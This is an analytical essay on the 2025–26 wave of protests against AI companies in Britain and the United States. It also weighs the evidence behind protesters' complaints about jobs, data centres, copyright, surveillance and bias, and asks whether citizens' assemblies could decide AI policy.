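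Some critics think the whole wave of protests is artificial. Eastman (2026) made that argument about September's protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue, in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative American blog. T-shirts and props are weak evidence, since organisers of most demonstrations bring them. The critics have a better argument in PauseAI's funding. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Outside money can pay for organisers, but it doesn't explain why so many people signed up in the fortnight when an insider resigned.

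In November, more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic as its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). On 21 November, PauseAI UK led about 1,000 people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Most of them were young, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. The organisers called for an international treaty to temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. One marcher compared this to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

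Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion used the same route two weeks later, on 5 December, for the second March Against the Machines. Mills describes hundreds of people walking behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and notes that police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, joined the march. Kumar (2026) gives the same route and also mentions the heads in the Telugu article *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, but calls the protest huge. Neither report gives an exact count, and it is unclear how many marchers stayed for the people's assembly Pull the Plug had scheduled for four o'clock.

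### Two camps on one march

The February march brought together two camps that have often distrusted each other. One, usually known as the AI ethics camp, campaigns against present harms. The other, the AI safety camp, mainly fears that companies will lose control of systems more capable than people and cause human extinction.

The quarrel is partly about attention. Someone who has lost her job to a chatbot may feel that talk of extinction distracts ministers from her problem. She may also suspect that this talk helps the companies by making their products sound very powerful. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, points out that few other manufacturers have warned so consistently that their product might destroy civilisation, and that fear is effective marketing.

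Safety campaigners reply that many of the warnings come from scientists with nothing to sell. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that he understood why people might suspect "some bizarre marketing stunt", but that many leading scientists agreed about the risk. It is hard to name a present harm that should take priority over even a few percent chance of extinction. But if the scientists are wrong about the risk, the campaign is directing limited public concern toward something that won't happen.

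The camps also want different laws. A pause on training more powerful models would leave today's chatbots and police surveillance systems running. Strict rules on copyright and surveillance would help the people those systems affect, but a company could obey them all and still build an AI system it can't control.

PauseAI and Pull the Plug could march together because both wanted the companies to slow down. PauseAI already had an active London group, while Pull the Plug was new and could reach people who had never thought much about superintelligence. The organisers estimated that each campaign supplied about half of the crowd.

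The groups described the march differently. PauseAI said in its press release that the marchers were demanding that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. In the same release, Pull the Plug's spokesperson complained that politicians were giving AI the power to change people's lives and hurt children, and that "we didn't get any say in it". A volunteer writing for Extinction Rebellion UK reported that everyone was asking for a pause, by which the volunteer meant a delay long enough for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI wants a pause to last until developers know how to make powerful AI safe.

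Individual protesters don't always fit the camps. Transformer spoke to a marcher with a master's degree in computational intelligence who doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but still gave extinction as his main concern. Some placards at Pull the Plug's own march in December read "Stop AI before it stops us", a slogan that would have suited a PauseAI rally.

Tactics may divide the allies more than beliefs do. PauseAI rejects protests that break the law. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked out" two activists who wanted to use civil disobedience. Disrupting a private dinner can amount to aggravated trespass, so Pull the Plug's October protest may have been something its partner PauseAI would not do. Nobody has reported that PauseAI was involved. Neither Mills nor Kumar names PauseAI as an organiser of the December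 march. That could be a sign of a split, but PauseAI had held its own large march only two weeks earlier and may not have wanted to organise another.

### Interrupted speeches

In September, environmental protesters disrupted the first two sessions of Dive In, a festival about diversity and inclusion in the insurance industry that is connected with Lloyd's. *Dive In's opening sessions disrupted by protesters* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that they accused insurers of hypocrisy over AI and fossil fuels. Climate campaigners have long targeted insurers because developers can rarely finance a large project without insurance, and the same reasoning applies to data centres.

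The Greenpeace protest in Berlin on 21 October is the closest known parallel to the London dinner. Huang was about 20 minutes into his speech, showing new hardware, when activists stood on chairs and held up a banner. Greenpeace says they also projected its message, "NVIDIA, clean up your dirty business", onto the stage. One of them asked Huang what he was doing about Nvidia chips found in Russian drones. Stanciuc reports that Huang told security staff to "give her a chance" and carried on with his speech after they led the protesters out.

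Greenpeace's complaint sounds much like Pull the Plug's. Greenpeace campaigner Benjamin Stephan accused Nvidia of building "an unchecked AI empire no one consented to". But Greenpeace's demands differ in that Nvidia could meet them without government help. Greenpeace wants the company's whole manufacturing supply chain to run on renewable energy by 2030. It also wants independent audits of everyone who sells Nvidia's products, to keep the chips from being used in military equipment or human rights abuses.

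Bloomberg, the *Wall Street Journal* and several technology sites covered the Berlin protest within hours, although Nvidia's live blog of the speech did not mention it. The London dinner received hardly any coverage. The Berlin protesters were from Greenpeace, which is famous, and they targeted Nvidia's chief executive at an event the company was streaming. Pull the Plug is a small group and interrupted a less senior speaker in a private room, so it had to supply any footage itself.

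In November 2025, a member of the legal defence team for the activist group Stop AI interrupted Sam Altman on stage at a San Francisco theatre to serve him with a subpoena. Stop AI's members were awaiting trial for blocking OpenAI's doors.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI wants a permanent global ban on superintelligent AI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the two activists whom Elmore had removed from PauseAI, founded it in 2024. KALW (2025), a San Francisco radio station, reported that the group held monthly protests and that in 2024 three members chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's offices to stop employees going to work.

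On 22 February 2025 members chained the front door shut, locked it and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS*. Because it was a Saturday, the blockade presumably kept few people from working.

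In 2026 a jury found Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of the protesters, guilty of four offences, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed a charge of interfering with a business because of concerns about free speech, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and told her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She may be the first person to go to jail for protesting against the development of AI, according to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Reichstadter had already spent time in custody. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that police arrested him for allegedly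 ignoring an order to keep away from OpenAI's premises.

About 20 people came to hear Kaufmyn announce her sentence. She said the group was turning its attention from AI executives to the city's legislators, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

The hunger strikes began on 1 September 2025, when Reichstadter sat down outside Anthropic's San Francisco office with water, vitamins and electrolytes but no food. He wanted the company to stop developing AI, and he wanted to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had not responded publicly by mid-September. Days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet started fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reports that Trazzi fainted and stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet planned to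 go on. Reichstadter's fast lasted 30 days, according to KALW.

Trazzi asked for less than Reichstadter. He wanted DeepMind to stop if the other companies did the same. By February 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said he would support a pause in principle, according to PauseAI. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him. A promise to stop if rivals do also requires little of a company while those rivals keep going.

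A fast on the pavement doesn't obstruct anyone, so it isn't direct action in the way that locking a door or interrupting a speech is.

### Violence

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. About an hour later police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nolan reports that he had a manifesto about AI causing human extinction. Two days later police arrested two more people after somebody fired a gun near Altman's property. In the following days it was still unclear whether the shooting was connected to Altman.

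In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI expelled him and alerted OpenAI and the police. No attack followed, and in July 2026 he was still missing.

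PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's online forum, including "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence. On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made peaceful organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

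Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, blames the movement's talk of imminent extinction, which she argues can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody tells them to hurt anyone. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of campaign groups and that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment.

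Weiss-Blatt has a point, because a person who believes that everyone will die in two years has a motive for desperate acts that a person worried about copyright doesn't have. But two men are too few to show how often such beliefs lead to violence, and tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days of hearing much the same warning. Campaigners also can't reasonably keep quiet about a danger they believe in because someone might react badly, although they can choose their words carefully and remove people who talk about violence. Her criticism applies less to Pull the Plug, which has mostly campaigned on present harms. The incidents above all happened in San Francisco, and neither Goldman nor Nolan mentions Pull the Plug in connection with them.

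### Is direct action growing?

Mills places the December march in a "sequence of escalating civil society actions" and says campaigners are pressing their case "through direct action". The sequence includes only one earlier protest, PauseAI's November rally, and neither event was direct action in the usual sense. Attendance at AI marches in London has grown since 2023, but only a few attendance figures are available.

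| Date | Protest in London | Turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first protest | 2 | Miller, speaking to Foot |
| Summer 2025 | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | First March Against the Machines | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI UK | About 1,000 | CiudadCCS and Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | Second March Against the Machines | Hundreds | Mills |

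Miller told Foot that the campaign had followed "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". PauseAI UK's organisers had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in February would have grown to roughly 700 by 21 November, and the actual turnout was higher. But Pull the Plug supplied about half of the February crowd, and Coxon's resignation, which no organiser could have planned, boosted the November rally. A curve based on so few points can't predict much, and the December figure is already below it.

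Signing up is also much easier than marching. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, then at most one person marched in November for every twenty who had joined PauseAI's campaign in September. Some of the marchers had surely been supporters for longer.

Nobody seems to have published a count of direct action in Britain. The best American figure is a Reuters report, cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez, of 142 demonstrations against data centres across 42 states in July 2026. However, the Reuters story is dated 18 July, so the number either covers little more than half the month or includes events that hadn't happened yet. It also counts demonstrations of every kind, and it can't show growth without a figure for an earlier month. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects, worth $98 billion, between April and June 2025. That figure measures results,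 and residents can delay a project by attending planning meetings without disrupting them.

Three interruptions between late September and the end of October look like an increase on the year before. But environmental campaigners carried out the ones at Dive In and in Berlin, and Pull the Plug has a co-founder from Extinction Rebellion. People who already interrupted events over oil and insurance may have started doing the same over AI. In San Francisco, Stop AI was moving away from company offices and towards City Hall. Press coverage is an unreliable guide to the trend. Journalists now report AI protests that they might once have ignored, but an interruption can still pass almost unnoticed, as the one at the London dinner did.

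The protests against AI companies are small compared with other movements. Transformer called the February turnout "tiny" by the standards of recent London protests, and the same is true of November's. In April 2019, police arrested more than 1,000 people at Extinction Rebellion's protests in London, about as many as attended the largest AI march of 2026.

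## Are the group's complaints about AI supported by evidence?

Pull the Plug gives no figures or sources for its complaints in its call for the December march. Evidence from elsewhere is much stronger for some of the complaints than for others.

### Economic growth

The group complains that the government and Big Tech promised more jobs and a bigger economy, and that "we've seen none of that". The claim about growth has become harder to defend. Britain's economy grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026), and computer programming had its fastest growth in three years. Grant Fitzner, chief economist at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), said businesses linked to AI had helped. EconoTimes' *UK GDP Growth Reaches 0.7% as Computer Programming Output Rises* (2026) puts the rise in programming at 4.4%, but notes that the ONS could not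 isolate how much AI and cloud computing had added to companies' turnover.

This growth may be limited to a few firms. Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce warned of "an emerging two-speed economy", in which a few larger firms are investing while the vast majority of smaller ones have stopped. An employee of a smaller firm could truthfully say they had seen no benefit.

If AI helps people work faster, output per hour should eventually rise. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Output rose by 2.0% while hours worked fell by 0.5%.

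However, the ONS had just changed how it counts hours. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) explains that the old method, which relied on asking people how long they had worked, increasingly overestimated their hours and so made productivity growth look too low. Output per hour has grown by 8.8% since 2019 by the new method, compared with 3.4% by the old one. Part of the improvement from the old figures to the new ones therefore comes from the change in measurement.

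The new method also raised average productivity growth for 2009 to 2019, from 0.7% a year to 1.3%. Growth of 8.8% since 2019 is about 1.2% a year, so productivity has grown no faster than in the decade before the pandemic. Growth was strong in the latest quarter, but the annual rate was between 1.5% and 1.7% in the three quarters before it.

In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, Batten (2026) of the Bank of England compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2023–25 with its contribution in 2010–19. Computer programming and consultancy added 0.01 percentage points a year in the earlier period and 0.10 in the later one. Industries where more firms used AI tended to improve more, but differences in AI use explained only about a tenth of the variation. Finance uses a lot of AI but still dragged productivity down. Batten presents the link as a correlation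 and doesn't claim that AI caused the gains.

Company executives have mostly noticed little effect from AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026 (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). In Britain, 71% of firms used some form of AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the past three years. The average reported gain was under 0.3%, though British executives expected a gain of 1.9% over the next three years.

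British companies in a survey by the bank Morgan Stanley reported a far higher average productivity gain from AI, 11.5%, according to Carrier Management (2026). But the survey covered five industries and included only firms that had used AI for at least a year. Firms that get little from AI may give it up before then, which would leave the more successful ones in the sample.

AI has probably added something to British growth, though nobody can say how much. The claim that it has added nothing is not shown.

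### Jobs

The job market is bad for young people. The Work Foundation's *UK remains trapped in a deepening jobs drought* (2026), a response to August's official figures, puts unemployment at 4.9% overall and 16.2% among people aged 16 to 24. Vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, excluding the pandemic. It is harder to tell how much of this AI has caused.

The most worrying British evidence comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink at King's College London. He compared firms whose employees did many tasks that AI can do with firms whose employees did few, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to PoliticsHome, he used millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. Firms in the first group cut total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. They also became 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies, according to *Generative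 AI* (2026), an article on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff. The article describes AI as an "amplifier" of weak youth employment, and probably not the only cause.

Schlicht (2026), in *Canaries in the column?*, found a similar pattern across occupations. Schlicht ranked 26 groups of occupations by how much of their work AI could do and compared changes in online job adverts from 2023 to early 2026. Adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 6% in the least exposed third, and 23% in customer service. But Schlicht thinks it is too early to blame AI with confidence, because employers had hired too many people after the pandemic and then faced higher labour costs and a weaker economy.

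Remote work may also be reducing the share of new jobs that go to juniors. Serôdio's *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics (LSE). Accountants, programmers and consultants can do much of their work from home, and AI can do much of it too. A junior accountant learns partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so training her costs more when they are at home. When Lambert and Schindler looked at AI and remote work separately, each seemed to reduce juniors' share of new jobs. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI fell to roughly zero.

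That seriously challenges the AI explanation, though it may not be decisive. When two causes affect almost the same jobs, their effects can be hard to separate statistically. Schlicht also points out that firms have largely finished moving to hybrid work, whereas AI is still spreading, so the relative effects of the two may change.

The timing doesn't fit AI very well either. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics found vacancies in exposed roles were already falling before ChatGPT's release and have risen since the summer of 2024. Schlicht's figures cover the whole period from 2023, so a steep early fall could hide a later recovery. AI systems have improved enormously since mid-2024, so if they were the main cause, one would expect the fall to have got worse.

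Serôdio notes that employment for 16- to 24-year-olds has fallen most steeply in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he ranks among the sectors least exposed to AI. He blames the rising cost of hiring young workers more than AI.

Graduates have reasons to worry, and Huck cites a survey in which 35% of graduates believed AI threatened their career prospects. But graduate recruitment has stabilised, according to the Institute of Student Employers' annual survey, summarised in ISE (2026). Employers received a record 141 applications per graduate job. AI may have inflated that number, since students who can produce a covering letter in seconds can apply to many more employers.

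American evidence is more alarming for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. They found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

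Employers' estimates of AI's effect on jobs in Britain differ widely. HCAMag's *AI job cuts hit UK hardest* reports that the Morgan Stanley survey found a net 8% fall in employment over a year at British firms using AI. Yotzov and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.14% over three years. Their figure is the better guide to the whole country because the British part of their survey matches the economy's mix of industries and its employment data have tracked official statistics for a decade. A 0.14% fall in Britain's roughly 28 million private-sector jobs would be about 40,000 jobs. The same executives expected a further 1.4% fall over the next three years, which would be nearly 400,000 jobs, mostly through hiring fewer people.

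Alongside these losses, AI is creating new jobs. London Datastore's *London’s workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* reports that AI companies are growing quickly and that, by March 2026, 7% of London's online job adverts asked for AI skills. Some of those adverts may be for existing posts with AI skills added to the requirements, so the 7% figure doesn't show how many jobs AI has created.

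Pull the Plug complains that the promised jobs haven't come, which is a weaker claim than saying AI has destroyed jobs. The evidence partly supports the complaint, since some of the jobs have come but none of these studies finds a net gain for Britain.

### Data centres

The group accuses AI of "massive damage to the environment". Data centres use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, and many of them mainly serve banks, shops and video streaming. The National Energy System Operator, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, has estimated that data centre growth could add up to 71 terawatt-hours of annual demand over 25 years, more than a fifth of what the country uses now.

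Nscale, a British data centre company, announced in 2025 that its planned site at Loughton in Essex would start with 50 megawatts of capacity. Running at full power all year, the site would use 438 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, as much as 162,000 homes using a typical 2,700 kilowatt-hours each. At a more realistic 70% of full power, it would use as much as about 114,000 homes. The surrounding district, Epping Forest, has only about 135,000 people.

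The effect on the climate is smaller. If the grid emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, running the site at full power would cause about 66,000 tonnes of emissions a year, less than 0.02% of Britain's greenhouse gas emissions. A hundred such sites would matter much more, especially if developers built gas turbines because they couldn't get a grid connection.

Water use varies widely between sites. In 2025 the trade body techUK published a survey of 73 data centres in England, carried out with the Environment Agency. About half used cooling systems that need no water, and 64% used less than 10,000 cubic metres a year, about as much as 80 homes. However, operators supplied the figures, and the survey covered existing sites, not the much larger ones developers are planning. Waterless cooling can also use more electricity. The Environment Agency expects England to be short of 5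 billion litres of water a day by 2055 unless the country acts, so even a new site that uses a modest amount can cause problems in a dry area.

Campaigners have had some success in planning disputes. In 2025 Angela Rayner, then housing secretary, approved a data centre at Iver in Buckinghamshire that the local council had refused. Global Action Plan, which later supported the February march, challenged the decision with Foxglove, a legal campaign group. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made an error over the project's climate measures and that the permission should not stand. The concession does not establish how much damage the data centre would do.

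This complaint is partly supported. The pressure on the grid is real, and a single site can dominate local electricity demand. Evidence that AI has already done massive damage in Britain is much harder to find.

### Copyright

Pull the Plug describes the training of language models as "theft of copyright". Training does begin with copying, because a developer downloads and stores text or pictures, usually in enormous numbers. Software turns each item into numbers, and the model predicts a missing part, such as the next word in a sentence. The software then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the next prediction. After billions of these adjustments, the developer can delete the downloaded copies and keep only the weights.

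The finished model doesn't store its training pictures as files, though it can sometimes reproduce an item that appeared often in the training data. Legal disputes therefore depend on whether the developer needed permission to copy the works for training, which country it copied them in, and whether the model's weights themselves count as a copy.

The main British case left much of this unresolved. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that this took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the country. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, but she later gave Getty permission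 to appeal. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, because some generated images had included versions of its watermark.

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court took a different view, holding that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside those models. The two cases involved different technology and law, but the Munich decision makes it risky to treat the Getty judgment as settling the question.

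British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis only when the research is non-commercial. A company would therefore normally need permission to train a commercial model in Britain, but it can avoid the rule by training abroad. In December 2024 the government proposed to let companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. Of those who answered the consultation question online, 3% supported this and 88% wanted a licence to be required in every case. Many respondents were artists and writers with an obvious interest in the outcome. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

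The evidence partly supports the group's complaint of "theft", a word that fits some cases better than others. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle an American lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge in that case had also ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an American exception with no exact British equivalent. Developers have copied a great deal of work without permission, but British courts have not ruled that such copying is unlawful wherever it happens.

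### Misinformation

AI systems often get the news wrong. In a 2025 study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. The study didn't measure how many people believed the mistakes.

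Deliberate deception is harder to count. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, looked for AI-generated falsehoods during the 2024 general election and identified 16 that went viral. It found no evidence that they changed the result. The tools have improved greatly since then, so a low count in 2024 is a poor guide to the next election. The count also excludes smaller deceptions, such as the use of a cloned voice to defraud one family.

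The evidence partly supports the group's complaint about "the rise of mass misinformation". It is well documented that AI gives unreliable answers on a large scale, but not that more British people hold false beliefs because of it.

### Surveillance

British police use AI to search crowds for wanted people. By its own account, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, made 962 arrests as a result, and had ten false alerts. The force can fairly say that mistakes were rare and that some of the people arrested were dangerous.

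But accuracy doesn't resolve the privacy objection, because even a perfectly accurate system would scan people the police have no reason to look for. The police scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest, and almost all of them belonged to such people. Whether the arrests justify this is a political judgement, but the evidence supports the claim that AI already enables large-scale surveillance.

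### Unequal harm

Pull the Plug argues that women, racialised people, trans people and those dealing with the social and justice systems suffer more of the harm. Some of the clearest figures on race come from facial recognition. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts concerned black people, though ten cases are too few to prove much. The National Physical Laboratory ran a better test, on the software police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, the software wrongly suggested a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 5.5% of those for black people and 9.9% of those for black women. Officers are supposed to check each suggestion, so a false match need not lead to an arrest, but it can still make an innocent person a suspect.

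Researchers at the LSE also found bias against women in AI summaries of adult social care records. They took 617 records, swapped the sex of the person described, and asked AI models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma tended to describe men's health problems in more serious terms, which could lead a social worker to offer a woman less help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference. The experiment shows that a model can introduce this bias, but not that any council has denied a woman care because of it.

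Women have also been the main targets of fake sexual images. In January 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress women in photographs.

There is much less evidence on trans people. The LSE study compared only men with women, and the facial recognition figures don't show separate results for trans people. Trans people may well face particular problems with systems that sort faces by sex, but these studies can't show how common such problems are in Britain. The evidence partly supports the claim and is strongest on race and sex.

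### Public services

The statement also blames AI for "pressure on our public services" without giving an example. In a government trial of Microsoft's AI assistant, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that saving time had made staff more productive, but that doesn't show that AI added to the pressure on them. AI could add to officials' work in other ways, for instance if people used it to send them longer complaints, but the group's claim remains unproven.

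### Control by American companies

Pull the Plug wants to take back control from "a handful of US tech companies". That description is close to the truth in cloud computing. The Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, concluded in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud infrastructure. Google was a distant third. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year, partly because moving data and rewriting software are expensive.

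These shares matter for AI because many British organisations run their AI systems on the same clouds. Nvidia's hold on the chip market adds to this dependence. The risk became visible in October 2025, when a fault at an Amazon data centre region in Virginia disrupted Lloyds Bank and the website of HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, and the public could only wait for it to be fixed.

Britain has more choice in the models themselves. A company can download a free Chinese or French model and run it on its own computers, and American developers compete fiercely for customers. Google DeepMind is based in London, though its American parent makes the final decisions. Parliament can still regulate any company that operates in Britain.

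The group exaggerates when it says these companies' influence reaches "every aspect of our lives". Evidence does support the claim that Britain depends on a few American companies for AI infrastructure.

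## Could binding citizens' assemblies decide AI policy?

Citizens' assemblies could decide parts of AI policy if Parliament first passed a law making their decisions binding. No national government seems to have given an assembly that much power. Most governments that have convened one have asked it for advice and then used the parts they liked.

### How an assembly works

Organisers start with a question and usually appoint an advisory group, with people from opposing sides, to check that the evidence will be balanced. Then they post invitations to thousands of random addresses. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020 to discuss how Britain should cut its greenhouse gas emissions, invited 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered.

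People who will give up several weekends to talk about policy aren't typical of their neighbours, so the organisers hold a second draw that corrects for known differences. Suppose 40% of adults are graduates, and half of graduates and half of non-graduates worry about AI. The invitations bring in 1,000 volunteers, but 70% of them are graduates, and 80% of the volunteers in each group are worried. If the organisers drew 100 of these volunteers at random, they would expect about 70 graduates and 80 worried people.

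The organisers could correct the first imbalance by drawing 40 names from the 700 graduates and 60 from the 300 others. The panel would then match the population on education, but about 80 of its members would still be worried about AI. To correct both imbalances, the organisers have to ask volunteers what they think of AI and fill four sets of places, one for each combination of education and opinion.

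| Volunteers | Number in the pool | Places | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, worried | 560 | 20 | 3.6% |
| Graduates, not worried | 140 | 20 | 14.3% |
| Non-graduates, worried | 240 | 30 | 12.5% |
| Non-graduates, not worried | 60 | 30 | 50% |

An unworried volunteer without a degree is 14 times as likely to get a place as a worried graduate. This is hard on the graduate, but if every volunteer had the same chance, the panel wouldn't resemble the public.

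The method corrects only for things the organisers ask about. Climate Assembly UK asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change, and an assembly on AI should ask volunteers how concerned they are about AI. Nobody can correct for willingness to volunteer, because everyone in the pool has it.

DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes assemblies, says in its *Impact Report 2025* that they typically meet for at least five or six days, usually over three to six months, and that members are paid. Members first hear from and question experts, campaigners and people the policy affects. They discuss the evidence at small tables, each with a neutral facilitator who encourages quieter members to speak. They then draft proposals and revise them after criticism from other tables. Finally, all members vote, and the organisers publish a report with the proposals and the votes for each.

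A close vote in a citizens' assembly does little to show that most of the public would agree. If exactly half of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, an assembly of 100 would, by chance, give it 55 or more votes nearly one time in five, but 60 or more only about 3% of the time. A binding assembly should therefore require more than a bare majority.

### What governments did with earlier assemblies

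Supporters most often cite Ireland, whose constitution had banned abortion in almost all circumstances since 1983. Politicians were afraid of the subject. Between November 2016 and April 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on it, and 64% of those voting backed legal abortion for any reason, most of them with a limit on the length of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, parliament called a referendum, and in May 2018 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

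The Irish assembly had no power to change the law. It gave nervous politicians a reason to act and some evidence of how the public might vote. Voters then made the binding decision. The assembly also discussed fixed-term parliaments and the running of referendums, with much less effect. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments that followed a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had changed that assembly's wording.

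France came closer to a binding promise. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 citizens how to cut the country's emissions fairly, and said their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. They gave him 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days he rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit. Ministers and parliament weakened many others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, which affected very few routes.

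Reporterre, an environmental news site, counted only about 10% of the French assembly's proposals as adopted unchanged. The government's count was far higher because it included proposals adopted in part. At their last meeting, the assembly's members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10.

Six House of Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, so ministers had never promised to follow it. Its 108 members made more than 50 recommendations in September 2020. One was to ban new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 to 2035. Two months later the government announced a ban for 2030, but it had already been consulting on bringing its planned ban forward. It did not adopt the assembly's proposal for a tax that rises the more often a person flies. There is no agreed figure for the share of the recommendations that became policy.

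In 2020, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gathered information on nearly 300 citizens' assemblies and similar panels, but found data on implementation for only 55. In about three quarters of those, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That is encouraging, but officials are probably more likely to keep records of the panels they listened to, and many of the 55 dealt with local matters much smaller than national AI policy.

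### The "first major" assembly on AI

The assembly that Pull the Plug called the UK's first major one on AI was probably the AI Sitting of the House of the People, a project run by Assemble. Assemble also led the discussion after the February march. In its invitation to the December discussion, Pull the Plug claimed a "democratic people's mandate" from the assembly but didn't name it. *The People's Charter*, from the House of the People, lists an AI Sitting as the project's second sitting and links to a donation page for it.

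The same page links to a charter on AI, so the members presumably agreed a set of demands. It is unclear what they recommended, how many members there were, and who funded the sitting apart from any individual donors. Until this is clear, there is no good reason to treat the results as a public mandate.

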